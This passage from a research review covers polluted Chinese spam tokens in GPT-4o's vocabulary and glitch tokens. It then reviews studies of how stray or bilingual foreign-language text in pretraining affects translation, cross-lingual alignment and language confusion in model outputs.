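| 3 | tiantian + zhong | 1,000 | tiantianzhong |
| 4 | tiantianzhong + caipiao | 1,000 | tiantianzhongcaipiao |
| 5 | ni + hao | 900 | nihao |

At step 3, *zhong + caipiao* also has a count of 1,000, and the program takes the pair that comes first. After four steps the whole advert is a single token, while "hello" is still two tokens. This is possible because the template's wording is fixed. If people had written about winning the lottery in 1,000 different ways, the counts would have been spread over many pairs and the joining would have stopped at short, useful words.

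A spam phrase can become a single token more easily in Chinese than in English. Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, usually divide it at spaces first and do not join pieces across them. This keeps the words of an English phrase separate, but a Chinese phrase has no spaces, so the tokenizer can merge all of it.

A larger vocabulary also has room for rarer phrases. *Problematic Tokens* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens and GPT-4o about 200,000. In one of its examples, GPT-4 needs 12 tokens for a piece of Chinese text that GPT-4o encodes in two. This makes GPT-4o faster, but some of its extra tokens are adverts. Yang and colleagues suggest that much of the best Chinese writing is on large mainland companies' closed platforms, where crawlers cannot collect it, while gambling and pornography sites are plentiful on the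 open web.

### Polluted tokens in GPT-4o and other models

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Tsinghua University give the most thorough count of polluted Chinese tokens in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*. They define a polluted token as one whose content is undesirable, uncommon or useless by the standards of mainstream Chinese, and sort these tokens into pornography, gambling, unofficial game services, online video and anomalous phrases.

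Twelve native speakers labelled the Chinese tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary. Many tokens required a web search because they look harmless. "Green grass", for example, is also the name of a pornographic app. Under their instructions, a doubtful phrase counted as pornography or gambling if at least three of the first five Google results were of that kind.

To check other vocabularies, Zhang and colleagues built a detector by further training GLM-4-32B, a Chinese language model, on the human labels. They gave it each token and its top ten search results. They applied it to nine vocabularies, used by 23 models from several companies. The table covers tokens of more than two Chinese characters.

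| Vocabulary | Pornography and gambling | All polluted tokens | Polluted share of long Chinese tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5 | 678 | 773 | 46.6% |
| BLOOM | 8 | 118 | 1.7% |
| Qwen 2, 2.5 and 3 | 14 | 48 | 1.0% |
| GLM-4 | 6 | 19 | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 6 | 17 | 0.2% |
| Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.2 | 2 | 6 | 5.8% |
| Gemma 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

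Pornography and gambling account for about 41% of GPT-4o's long Chinese tokens. Zhang and colleagues reported "more than 23%" in the abstract published in the conference proceedings and more than 40% in a revised version of the paper. The higher figure matches the counts in the table.

GPT-4o's vocabulary is the clear outlier. The counts for the other companies' models are probably too high, because the detector flagged some ordinary words. The only token it flagged in Gemma's vocabulary means "of game". In DeepSeek's it flagged "sexual disease" and "play game", and in Qwen's it flagged the name of iQiYi, a large commercial video site. Llama's 5.8% is less alarming than it looks, because it represents six tokens out of only about 100.

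OpenAI kept this vocabulary for later models. As of August 2025, Zhang and colleagues found the same tokens in GPT-5 and in gpt-oss, the company's open-weight models.

### Tokens that a model has barely learned

Models often fail to learn what a spam token means, so the token can do more harm than wasting a vocabulary entry. A model represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts as the token appears in the text. If a token hardly ever appears, its embedding stays close to its meaningless starting values. Researchers call such tokens under-trained, or glitch tokens if they cause strange output.

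In 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins found tokens that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not repeat correctly. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) explains that this usually happens because a phrase is common in the sample used to build the vocabulary but rare in the text used to train the model.

Byte-pair encoding can also create useless tokens by itself. In the invented example, *tiantianzhong* is needed at step 3 to build the full phrase. After step 4, the tokenizer encodes the full phrase as one token, so *tiantianzhong* never appears on its own and the model is not trained on it.

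GPT-4o encodes some long Chinese phrases as single tokens, and it handles them much less reliably than GPT-4, which splits them into shorter pieces. Yang and colleagues asked both models to write sentences using 166 Chinese tokens from GPT-4o's vocabulary, with up to 20 of each length from two to eleven characters. GPT-4 included the requested phrase 81% of the time and GPT-4o 45%. When the researchers first broke the phrases into shorter words, GPT-4o's rate rose to 84%. GPT-4o could therefore process most of the words but often failed to recognise them when they were combined into one token.

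Some of GPT-4o's answers had nothing to do with the request. When asked for a sentence containing the token for "WeChat official account: win the lottery every day", it wrote about using new vocabulary to express oneself better. It was also asked what the token meant, and it explained a different phrase, about faking transaction volume on WeChat.

Zhang and colleagues tested polluted and ordinary tokens separately. They asked several models to explain each token and to repeat it exactly, and used DeepSeek-V3 to judge the explanations.

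| Model | Explained, ordinary | Explained, polluted | Repeated, ordinary | Repeated, polluted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86% | 72% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 44% | 96% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 46% | 97% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 91% | 40% | 93% | 37% |

GPT-4 Turbo is a useful comparison because its vocabulary has none of these tokens. It could repeat every phrase, so the phrases are not hard to copy. Its explanations were still 14 points worse for polluted tokens, probably because some of the slang is obscure. Obscure slang would then account for about a third of GPT-4o's 44-point drop.

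When GPT-4o received one polluted token, it tended to produce others. Zhang and colleagues suggest that page junk explains this. On a Chinese news page in mC4, they found ordinary news in the middle and spam at the top and bottom, including one gambling token that appeared 67 times. They argue that a model trained on many such pages would learn that spam phrases follow one another, but would never learn to use them sensibly because developers leave this material out of later training. They support this explanation with a single page and did not test it by training a model.

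Spam is only one source of under-trained tokens. *From Where Words Come* (2026) examines three coding models. In StarCoder2, 44% of the under-trained tokens were variable names or parts of them, which the researchers attribute to overfitting on a few large code collections. In CodeGemma and Qwen 2.5 Coder, most were words or characters in non-Latin scripts.

A long phrase can be a good token if the model sees it often enough. *MUTANT* (2025) compares two tokenizers for Indian languages, trained on the same corpus, with vocabularies of similar size. One could join several words into a single token for the last tenth of its vocabulary. To find under-trained tokens, the researchers added dummy tokens that never occur in the text and looked for real tokens with similar embeddings. The tokenizer with multi-word tokens had far fewer under-trained tokens.

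Developers can also repair the problem after training. *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes splitting the text around a glitch token differently, without changing the model's parameters. Results from Yang and colleagues suggest this can work, since splitting the phrases into shorter pieces restored most of GPT-4o's ability to use them.

### Can a vocabulary reveal the training text?

OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training data, so Zhang and colleagues tried to work backwards from its vocabulary. Byte-pair encoding adds frequent tokens first, which means that a token's number in the vocabulary is a rough guide to how common it was. They trained tokenizers on open corpora, counted every token, and fitted curves of the form

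frequency = *e*^*a* × (token number)^*b*,

with separate values of *a* and *b* for a low, a middle and a high estimate.

They then applied the middle curve to the Chinese name of a Japanese pornographic actress, which is token 185,946 of GPT-4o. The curve put the name at 0.000085% of the text. Most of the text on a page about the actress consists of other words, so they divided this by the name's share of such pages in Common Crawl. The published result, 0.5%, implies that the name makes up about 0.017% of the text on those pages:

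0.000085% ÷ 0.017% = 0.5%.

As a check, they trained a new tokenizer on a version of The Pile in which pages about the actress made up 0.5% of the data. Her name became token 181,497, close to its position in GPT-4o's vocabulary. Larger or smaller shares gave clearly different token numbers.

It is unclear whether the 0.5% is a share of all GPT-4o's training data, as in the paper's abstract, or of only the Chinese part, as in its introduction. The formula also divides by Chinese tokens alone. If 5% of the training text were Chinese (an invented figure), 0.5% of the Chinese text would be only 0.025% of the whole.

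Zhang and colleagues also estimate that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as a polite form of "hello". But the two tokens are close together in the vocabulary, at 185,946 and 188,633, so the curve gives them nearly the same frequency. Most of the gap seems to arise because the formula weights by length, and the name has five characters while the greeting has two. The two were probably about equally common, which is still remarkable.

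The larger problem is that the method measures the text used to build the vocabulary, which may differ from the text used to train the model. DeepSeek built its tokenizer from a 24-gigabyte sample. Meta took most of Llama 3's vocabulary from an OpenAI tokenizer and added 28,000 tokens for other languages. OpenAI could have built GPT-4o's vocabulary from raw web text and filtered out the spam before training the model.

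GPT-4o's mistakes are some evidence that its training text contained less spam than the tokenizer's. If polluted tokens had appeared in that text as often as ordinary tokens with similar numbers, the model should have learned to repeat them about as well, but it failed on nearly half. Zhang and colleagues prefer the explanation that the pretraining text contained plenty of spam and later training text contained none, which is also possible. Until OpenAI releases more information, the 0.5% is better read as an estimate for the tokenizer's text than for the model's.

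Because mC4 is an open corpus, the method's estimate could be compared with the true share. The estimate was that polluted tokens made up 3.1% of the Chinese text in mC4, while a count that checked each token by hand gave 2.1%. The estimate was about 50% higher than the true share, even though the tokenizer in this test came from the same corpus.

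## What does stray foreign-language text teach a model?

Stray foreign-language text teaches a model to translate if the translation is in the same document. In the most direct experiment, removing the 2% of documents that contained two languages cut translation scores by more than half. Restoring only the documents that contained translations, about 0.3% of the corpus, reversed most of the loss. Unrelated fragments, such as a French plug-in warning in an English article, probably teach a model very little, but no published experiment seems to have tested them on their own.

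### Foreign text in "English" training sets

Researchers had noticed that models supposedly trained only on English could handle other languages surprisingly well. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, checked for other languages in the training text by running the language identifier fastText on the lines of six English corpora. Less than 1% of the training text of well-known English models was in other languages, but this came to hundreds of millions of tokens in large corpora. The totals ranged from 300,000 to 406 million tokens.

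In a sample of 200 lines flagged as foreign from each corpus, most contained only foreign text. In C4, 22 of the 200 mixed English with another language and four contained translations. The language identifier also flagged some plain English by mistake, which made up about a quarter of the flagged lines in a corpus of stories.

Blevins and Zettlemoyer then tested three English models, BERT, RoBERTa and T5, on labelling parts of speech in about 50 languages. RoBERTa did better in languages that were more common in its training text, with a rank correlation of 0.59 for the smaller version and 0.67 for the larger one. The correlations were weaker for BERT (about 0.3) and T5 (0.13), probably because their tokenizers replace many unfamiliar characters with a placeholder.

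These correlations do not show that the stray text caused the ability. German and Spanish are common on the web, but they also share an alphabet and many words with English, which alone could help a model. The amount of text predicted the scores better than grammatical similarity to English did, but grammatical similarity does not account for shared vocabulary. Blevins and Zettlemoyer say the obvious next step is to retrain the models on text verified to be English, but that this is nearly impossible at such a scale.

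Gogoulou, Lesort and colleagues (2023) had the same difficulty with Nordic languages in *Continual Learning Under Language Shift*. They trained a separate 1.3-billion-parameter model on each language and measured its loss on English.

| Training language | Documents labelled English | Loss on English |
|---|---|---|
| English | 99.8% | 2.79 |
| Danish | 1.3% | 2.92 |
| Norwegian | 3.2% | 2.95 |
| Icelandic | 0.5% | 4.15 |

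The Danish and Norwegian models predicted English almost as well as the English model did, and stray English is a plausible reason. But Icelandic has both the least English in its corpus and the grammar least like English, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of stray English from that of similar grammar. The amount of English also cannot fully explain the results, since the Norwegian corpus had more than twice as much as the Danish one, but the Norwegian model did slightly worse.

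*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that 3-billion-parameter models trained on many languages, but not English, had lower loss on English when widely used languages made up a larger share of the training data. The paper attributes this to the similarity between English and languages such as German and French, but English fragments left in German and French web pages could also have lowered the loss.

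### Removing mixed-language documents

Shao and colleagues tested for cause by removing the mixed text and training again. For each of German, Spanish and French, they combined 60 billion tokens of that language with 60 billion tokens of English. They then trained a model with 1.35 billion parameters from scratch on each of four versions of the corpus:

- all documents
- no bilingual documents
- no bilingual documents except parallel ones (translations)
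- no bilingual documents except code-switching ones (related but different content)

This made 12 models, each trained on 143 billion tokens. Shao and colleagues tested them on translation with five worked examples in the prompt and scored the output with BLEU.

BLEU measures how many of the output's word sequences also occur in a human translation. Let p₁ be the share of the output's single words that match, p₂ the share of its two-word sequences, and so on up to p₄. Then

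BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

B is a penalty for leaving things out. It is 1 if the output is at least as long as the human translation. Otherwise it is *e*^(1 − *r*/*c*), where *r* is the length of the human translation and *c* is the length of the output.

Suppose the human translation is "Prune the apple tree in late winter" and the model writes "Prune the apple tree in winter". All six of the model's words match, as do four of its five two-word sequences, three of its four three-word sequences and two of its three four-word sequences. The product of these shares is 0.4, and its fourth root is 0.80. B is 0.85, so the score is 67. Real scores are much lower because a sentence can be translated well in many ways. Researchers add up the matches over a whole test set before computing the score. A model that leaves the sentence in the original language scores close to zero.

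The table gives the BLEU scores in each direction.

| Direction | All documents | No bilingual documents | Parallel restored | Code-switching restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 16.2 | 5.0 | 17.0 | 4.6 |
| German to English | 24.6 | 14.5 | 21.3 | 14.9 |
| English to Spanish | 17.7 | 6.6 | 17.3 | 11.4 |
| Spanish to English | 21.4 | 8.3 | 20.1 | 16.0 |
| English to French | 25.4 | 12.1 | 22.7 | 17.4 |
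| French to English | 28.6 | 15.3 | 28.8 | 18.7 |
| Published average | 22.3 | 9.8 | 20.2 | 12.4 |

The published averages contain a small error, because the last three columns average 10.3, 21.2 and 13.8. With either set of averages, removing the bilingual documents more than halved the score, and restoring the parallel ones recovered most of the loss.

Shao and colleagues conclude that code-switching documents contribute very little to translation, and *A Two-Way Street* (2026), a survey of research on mixed-language text and speech, repeats this. That is true for German, where the scores hardly changed. But restoring these documents recovered 7.7 of the 13.1 points lost in Spanish-to-English translation and 5.3 of the 13.3 lost in English-to-French. Some of the documents may also contain translations, since writers who quote a foreign phrase often explain it. There seems to have been only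 one run for each version, so the difference between German and the other languages could partly be chance.

### Why translation got worse

The models trained without bilingual documents often failed to write in the requested language. Shao and colleagues sampled 1,000 translations from English to German and had a larger model identify the language of each. The model trained on all documents wrote German in 86.6% of cases. The model trained without bilingual documents did so in 43.6%, and most of its other outputs were in English.

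When it did write German, the translation was worse. Counting only German outputs, its BLEU score was 7.7, compared with 17.4 for the model trained on everything. (A caption in the paper gives 18.5 and 25.1, a smaller gap, but the table and the main text agree on the lower figures.) By the lower figures, either failure alone would have roughly halved the overall score. Restoring the parallel documents fixed both problems, but restoring the code-switching documents fixed neither.

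Shao and colleagues also read 100 of the German outputs. The model usually conveyed who did what but lost details. In one sentence about students who should receive a grant immediately, it dropped "immediately". In another, it translated "kids" as "Familie" (family).

Copying a word instead of translating it may be an early stage of learning to translate. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on nine languages and tested how well it translated single words, using versions saved every 185 million tokens. At one stage, the model wrongly copied up to 56% of its answers from the prompt. Sometimes it copied only the beginning of a word. When asked to translate the German word "irrtümlich" ("mistaken") into French, it kept the first token and wrote "irréparable".

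After about 11 billion tokens of training, the model began to translate words that share no tokens with their translations, and its overall accuracy eventually reached 32%. Körner and colleagues did not deliberately add parallel text, but their web data contained a little, so the experiment does not show that a model can learn to translate without it.

### Abilities that hardly changed

Removing bilingual documents had little effect on anything except translation. Shao and colleagues tested the German and Spanish models on questions about a passage. With the documents removed, accuracy fell from 30.4% to 27.5% when the passage was in one language and the question and answer were in another, and rose from 21.7% to 23.2% when only the question was in a different language. The English HellaSwag score rose from 39.1% to 39.4%. The largest changes were in French, where the score on a paraphrase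 test fell by 4.7 points and the score on a test of what pronouns refer to rose by 4.8, which looks like chance.

These tests may be poor at detecting transfer between languages. Most are entirely in one language, and each model had trained on about 60 billion tokens of that language, so it had little to gain from what it had learned in the other. Some scores were also close to chance, including the paraphrase scores, where guessing gives 50%.

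The models' internal representations suggest why translation suffered more. Two languages are aligned if the model represents a sentence and its translation by similar lists of numbers. Shao and colleagues measured alignment at each layer by taking 3,000 pairs of translated sentences and checking how often a sentence's closest match in the other language was its own translation. They did the same with 2,000 pairs of words.

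| Layer | Sentences, all documents | Sentences, no bilingual documents | Words, all documents | Words, no bilingual documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60.6% | 55.9% | 40.7% | 19.7% |
| 12 | 93.7% | 92.5% | 68.7% | 55.1% |
| 23 | 81.2% | 79.4% | 25.5% | 18.4% |

Without bilingual documents, sentences stayed almost as well aligned across languages, but word alignment worsened more. It seems a model can learn from separate texts that two sentences are about the same thing, but has more trouble learning which words correspond.

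*Just Go Parallel* (2025) reports that models trained without deliberately added parallel text translated a word correctly more often if it had appeared in the same 2,048-token stretch of training text as its translation. Word frequency may explain some of this, because common words are more likely to appear near their translations and are also easier to learn.

### The experiment that is missing

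Shao and colleagues did not measure the effect of multilingual boilerplate on its own. It belongs to their miscellaneous class, which they removed along with the other bilingual documents and did not restore separately because the text in the two languages is unrelated.

Their results do make it unlikely that miscellaneous documents have a large effect on translation. The model trained on all documents had code-switching and miscellaneous documents that the model with only parallel text restored lacked. Yet the model trained on all documents scored only 1.1 points higher on average over the six directions, and slightly lower from English to German. Miscellaneous documents could have a large effect only if code-switching documents cancelled it out.

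The missing experiment would train three more models, one per language pair, on the corpus with no bilingual documents plus the miscellaneous documents. The miscellaneous documents make up about 0.3% of the full corpus, roughly as much as the parallel ones, so the two results would be easy to compare. Each model took about 6,144 A100 GPU-hours to train, so three would take about 18,400. The effect is probably small, so distinguishing it from chance would require repeating each run.

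Restoring whole documents would also restore the useful articles around the boilerplate. A better design would train one model on the documents as they are and another on the same documents with the foreign fragments cut out. A third model could train on a version with the fragments translated into the language of the page. If the French plug-in warning did more harm than an English one in the same place, some of the harm would come from the language and not just the interruption. The tests should cover translation, loss on clean text, and how often a model changes language in the middle of an answer.

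No later study appears to have run this experiment. The best available evidence comes from an older removal experiment at Google and a 2026 experiment with random foreign words.

### Unrelated text in Google's PaLM

In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) studied PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model that could translate even though nobody had deliberately trained it on translations. They split its training text into pieces of up to 2,048 tokens and searched for pieces containing English and any of 44 other languages. They found that 1.4% of the pieces were bilingual and 0.34% contained at least one translated sentence. The training text held more than 30 million translated sentence pairs.

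These accidental translations were good. A small translation system trained on 3.3 million of the French–English pairs scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for one trained on as many pairs from a standard translation dataset.

Briakou and colleagues also read 100 of the English–French pieces:

| Relation between the two languages | Pieces |
|---|---|
| Unrelated text that happened to be on the same page | 24 |
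| Names or references in their original language | 21 |
| Translation | 20 |
| Related content, but not a translation | 20 |
| Code-switching in a conversation | 10 |
| Detection error | 5 |

Unrelated text was more common in PaLM's training text than in the corpus of Shao and colleagues, where it made up 12% of English–French bilingual documents. But the two studies define unrelated text differently, and half of PaLM's training text came from social media.

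Briakou and colleagues measured the effects by training smaller versions of PaLM. They removed the pieces with translations, then all other bilingual pieces, and finally all remaining text in other languages. At each step they replaced the removed text with text from the remaining groups. The table gives BLEU scores for translating into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, with no worked examples in the prompt.

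| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| No translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| No bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

The change from "no translations" to "no bilingual text" is the closest anyone has come to measuring the effect of unrelated foreign text. In the French sample, about a third of the correctly detected pieces that were not translations contained unrelated text. Removing all of these bilingual pieces lowered the smaller model's score by 1.2 points and left the larger one's unchanged. With five worked examples in the prompt, the scores fell by 2.8 and 1.5 points. The other two-thirds, such as quotations and conversations, seem more likely than the unrelated text to explain these drops, but the experiment did not test the two groups separately.

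Removing translations also lowered performance less in the larger model, by 1.8 points compared with 7.4 in the smaller one. Shao and colleagues' models were close in size to the smaller model, so a large model may depend less on bilingual documents than their results suggest.

Accidental translations may also teach a model to recognise a request for translation. On web pages, a translated sentence often follows a label such as "French:" or "Français:". When Briakou and colleagues changed the labels in PaLM's prompts from the languages' English names to their native names, the share of translations out of English that were in the right language rose from 69% to 97%. When the prompts included five worked examples, the choice of label made no difference.

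### Random foreign words

Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, tested deliberately useless foreign text. They trained small models on 100 million words of English, Dutch and Chinese, with eight repeat runs for each version of the corpus. In one version, they made "word salad" by replacing about 35% of the longer words in a third of the text with random words from another language. In Chinese text, they inserted the foreign words instead of replacing existing ones.

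The random foreign words did not align the languages, and they slightly lowered the average score on a broad set of tests, from 46.44 to 46.08. The drop is a little more than twice its standard error, so it may be real, but it is very small given that these words made up as much as about a tenth of the text. By comparison, stray foreign text probably makes up well under 0.3% of the tokens in a cleaned web corpus.

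The comparison with boilerplate is loose, because word salad breaks up sentences, while a French plug-in warning is a complete sentence that a model can learn to predict. The models were also tiny by current standards. Still, the result suggests that foreign words have to fit the meaning of the surrounding text for a model to connect the two languages, and that appearing in the same document is not enough.

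### Alignment without shared documents

Models can represent different languages in similar ways even when their training data contains almost no mixed-language text. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) compared models each trained on a single language. The models in their main comparison covered nine languages and shared no parameters, vocabulary or training text. An audit found that English made up at most 0.1% of the non-English corpora, or about 1 megabyte in a 1,000-megabyte corpus.

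Zhou and colleagues gave each model the same sentences in its own language, then compared which sentences each model represented as similar to each other. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between two models was 0.78. When the researchers shuffled the sentences so that they no longer matched between models, it fell to 0.17.

They also fitted a rotation on about 4,000 translated sentence pairs to try to convert one model's representations into another's. A rotation turns the whole set of representations without changing the angles between them. After the rotation, a sentence's closest match in the other model was its translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% before.

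The rotation also carried facts from the English model to the German one. While the German model was completing a sentence about a country's capital, Zhou and colleagues replaced its representation of that country, say France, with the English model's rotated representation of another country. This made the second country's capital a more likely answer in 85% of cases, compared with about 50% for random replacements.

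These results support Shao and colleagues' finding that sentences stay aligned without bilingual documents. They also make it unlikely that stray text is the main reason for alignment. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that such text may contribute a little, especially in the noisier corpora of small languages. If their audit labelled whole documents, it would also have missed short English fragments inside them.

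However, the models did not learn to translate by themselves. The researchers had to supply translated sentences to calculate the rotation. Two models may arrange the same ideas in the same pattern even if neither links English words to their German equivalents.

### Facts that do not cross over

A similar gap can exist inside a single model. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, trained models on equal amounts of English and Arabic and added 2,048 invented facts, such as that a company named Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared between 0 and 1,000 times in each language. They then fitted the equation

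accuracy in language A = α + β_A × N_A + β_B × N_B,

where N_A and N_B are the numbers of times the fact appeared in languages A and B. The ratio β_B/β_A measures how much one appearance in the other language is worth, compared with one in the language of the question.

Training a 360-million-parameter model on a fact 1,000 times in one language helped it answer questions in the other about as much as training it on the fact nine times in that other language, a ratio of 0.9%. With 7 billion parameters, the ratio was still only 5.9%.

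To find out why, Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English that were identical except that each had its own set of tokens. No knowledge passed between the copies. The model had learned similar patterns for both, and a simple transformation could largely match one to the other, but the model had not connected the matching tokens. When the researchers forced each pair of matching tokens to share half of their numbers, the ratio rose to 83%.

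### Mixing languages on purpose

If documents that connect two languages are useful and rare, developers could make more of them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this for Chinese in *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training*, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 60 billion tokens of English and only 600 million of Chinese.

The first experiment replaced the existing mixed text with single-language documents. The model became much worse at Chinese. Its perplexity on Chinese Wikipedia rose from 40.5 to 66.0, its average accuracy on two Chinese tests fell from 37.9% to 32.8%, and a measure of alignment with English fell from 0.66 to 0.43.

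This seems to contradict Shao and colleagues, who found that bilingual documents hardly mattered outside translation. One likely reason is that their models were trained on 100 times as much text in the second language. A model trained on very little Chinese text has much more to gain from English. The definitions also differ, since Wang and colleagues count translations in brackets as code-switching.

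Another possible reason is that removing the mixed documents changed the subject matter of the Chinese text. About half of the Chinese documents contained some English, often only a name such as "Microsoft" or a scientific term. Without them, the model probably saw fewer pages about technology and science, which would make an encyclopedia harder to predict. The control experiment replaced other documents and kept all the mixed ones, so it does not rule out this explanation.

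Wang and colleagues also found that 19% of the mixed segments in the English corpus and 24% in the Chinese corpus were unrelated to the surrounding text. Many of the unrelated segments in the English corpus were nonsense or Japanese text. The researchers did not test the unrelated segments separately either.

They then used language models to translate words and sentences in the English documents into Chinese. Adding 100 million tokens of Chinese this way raised average accuracy on 12 Chinese tests from 41.4% to 43.1%, about as much as adding 2 billion tokens of ordinary Chinese text, which raised it to 43.0%. The mixed text was not a full substitute, because the ordinary text was much better for predicting Chinese Wikipedia, with a perplexity of 29.0 compared with 38.5. The method also relies on models that can already translate, which add knowledge that the training text did not contain.

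The mixed text did little harm to English. After 2 billion tokens of it were added, average accuracy on English tests rose from 58.8% to between 59.1 and 59.4%, and perplexity rose by at most 0.5. Stray foreign fragments are far rarer, so they probably do little damage to a model's English, at least if they are as easy to learn as these translations.

Rooryck and colleagues found that coherent mixing strongly aligned English and Chinese but barely improved test scores. They used a language model to translate some of the words or sentences in two-thirds of their corpus. When the models saw the mixed text first and ordinary documents last, they matched an English sentence to its Chinese translation 61.4% of the time, compared with 5.5% without mixing. The average test score rose only from 46.36 to 46.72. When the documents were in random order, mixing made no clear difference to the score.

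Other methods of mixing languages have been less successful. *Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training* (2026) reports that code-switched text generally helped models of English and Dutch, but made models of English and Chinese worse at grammar and at matching translated sentences. The paper suggests that more reliable bilingual dictionaries might change this. Gaber and colleagues also swapped words using a dictionary, and the value of a fact learned in the other language rose only from 0.9% to 2.2%. Because a dictionary ignores context, it can insert the wrong sense of a word, and the result may be closer to word salad than to real code-switching.

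At least one developer deliberately puts unrelated documents in different languages next to each other. *Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025) describes a Korean-focused model from Trillion Labs whose training sequences each combine English with another language. The company leaves attention between the documents unmasked, hoping that the model will connect the languages. The model performed well in Korean although only about a tenth of its training text was in languages other than English. But the report's ablations cover data choice and vocabulary size, not how documents were combined into sequences, so it is unclear whether having unrelated foreign text in the same sequence helped.

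## Does mixed-language training text affect the language and consistency of answers?

There is little evidence that stray foreign text in pretraining makes a model answer in the wrong language, whereas later training has a large, measured effect on which language it uses. Whether a model gives the same answer in two languages depends mainly on how often the fact appeared in its training data in each language. Some experiments suggest that meaningful mixing of languages can help, but a French plug-in warning in an English article probably can't, because it is unrelated to the article's subject.

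### How often do models use the wrong language?

Language confusion is output in a language that the user did not ask for or expect. A model might answer a German question in English, switch to English halfway through, or put one Chinese word into a Korean sentence. Researchers therefore measure it at several levels. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) runs the language identifier fastText on the whole response and then on each line, and checks the script of individual tokens.

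An answer can pass or fail a language check depending on whether the check covers the whole response or each line. Suppose a model answers a French question in ten lines, nine in French and one in English. A check of the whole response would probably label it French and pass it. Line-level accuracy would be 90%, but the answer would fail under the line-level pass rate, which requires every line to be in the right language.

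The leading models of 2025 still sometimes put a few characters from the wrong script in their answers. In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked models to translate English sentences into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai. They used only sentences whose human translation has no Latin letters, so any Latin letter in the output was probably a mistake. The table gives the percentage of answers with at least one character from the wrong script.

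| Model | Chinese or Japanese characters | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.67 | 1.06 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.27 | 5.07 |

This method misses confusion between languages that share a script, such as Spanish and English. It also covers only translation, where the prompt names the language of the answer.

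### Where does the switch happen?

Models trained mostly on English can answer in the wrong language far more often. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) gave Meta's Llama 3 8B questions in 15 languages and expected each answer in the language of its question. Only 36.5% of the answers were in the right language on every line. Most of the others switched to English.

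Nie and colleagues call the first token in the wrong language the confusion point. To test how much it matters, they replaced that one token with the token chosen by a version of Llama 3 further trained on multilingual conversations, then let the original model continue. The table gives line-level pass rates in percent.

| Language | Llama 3 8B | One token replaced | Multilingual version |
|---|---|---|---|
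| English | 99.5 | 99.0 | 98.5 |
| Spanish | 73.0 | 94.3 | 98.3 |
| German | 19.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 |
| Chinese | 19.3 | 57.3 | 88.8 |
| Hindi | 8.0 | 37.0 | 97.0 |
| Average of 15 | 36.5 | 68.9 | 96.8 |

Changing a single token closed more than half of the gap between the two models. Llama 3 could therefore often continue in the right language once it had started in it, but it tended to produce the wrong token at one position.

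To see how that choice arises, Nie and colleagues converted the model's internal state at each layer into a list of likely next tokens. English tokens dominated the early and middle layers, even when the model went on to answer correctly in Arabic or Chinese. Tokens of the right language overtook English in the last few layers when the answer was correct, but not when it was confused. The individual units that most influenced the wrong token were also concentrated in the last layers, and adjusting only 100 of them substantially reduced the confusion.

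### A gate on the next token

Zhang and colleagues found that at confusion points in Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, the model's top choice was a token in the wrong language 57% of the time. However, a token in the right language was among its top three choices in 99% of cases.

Part of the reason may be an imbalance in how the model represents tokens. Its score for a token is

score = ‖h‖ × ‖e‖ × cos(h, e),

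where h is the list of numbers for the model's current state and e is the list for the token. The lengths of these lists, viewed as arrows, are ‖h‖ and ‖e‖, and the cosine measures how closely their directions match. A token can therefore get a high score because it fits the context or because its arrow is long.

In an invented example, ‖h‖ is 10. A suitable Thai token has a vector with length 1.0 and cosine 0.30, so it scores 3.0. A less suitable Chinese token has a vector with length 1.3 and cosine 0.25, so it scores 3.25 and is about 28% more likely than the Thai one. If both vectors had length 1.0, the scores would be 3.0 and 2.5, and the Thai token would be more likely.

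In Qwen3 8B, 10.7% of Chinese and Japanese tokens were among the longest 5% of all tokens, compared with 4.6% of Latin-script tokens and 0.14% of tokens of less common languages. If length were unrelated to language, each share would be about 5%. But length cannot be the whole explanation for Chinese or Japanese characters appearing in answers. In OpenAI's gpt-oss, they appeared in 0.38% of answers to programming problems in Arabic and Hebrew, even though none of the model's Chinese or Japanese tokens were among the longest 5%.

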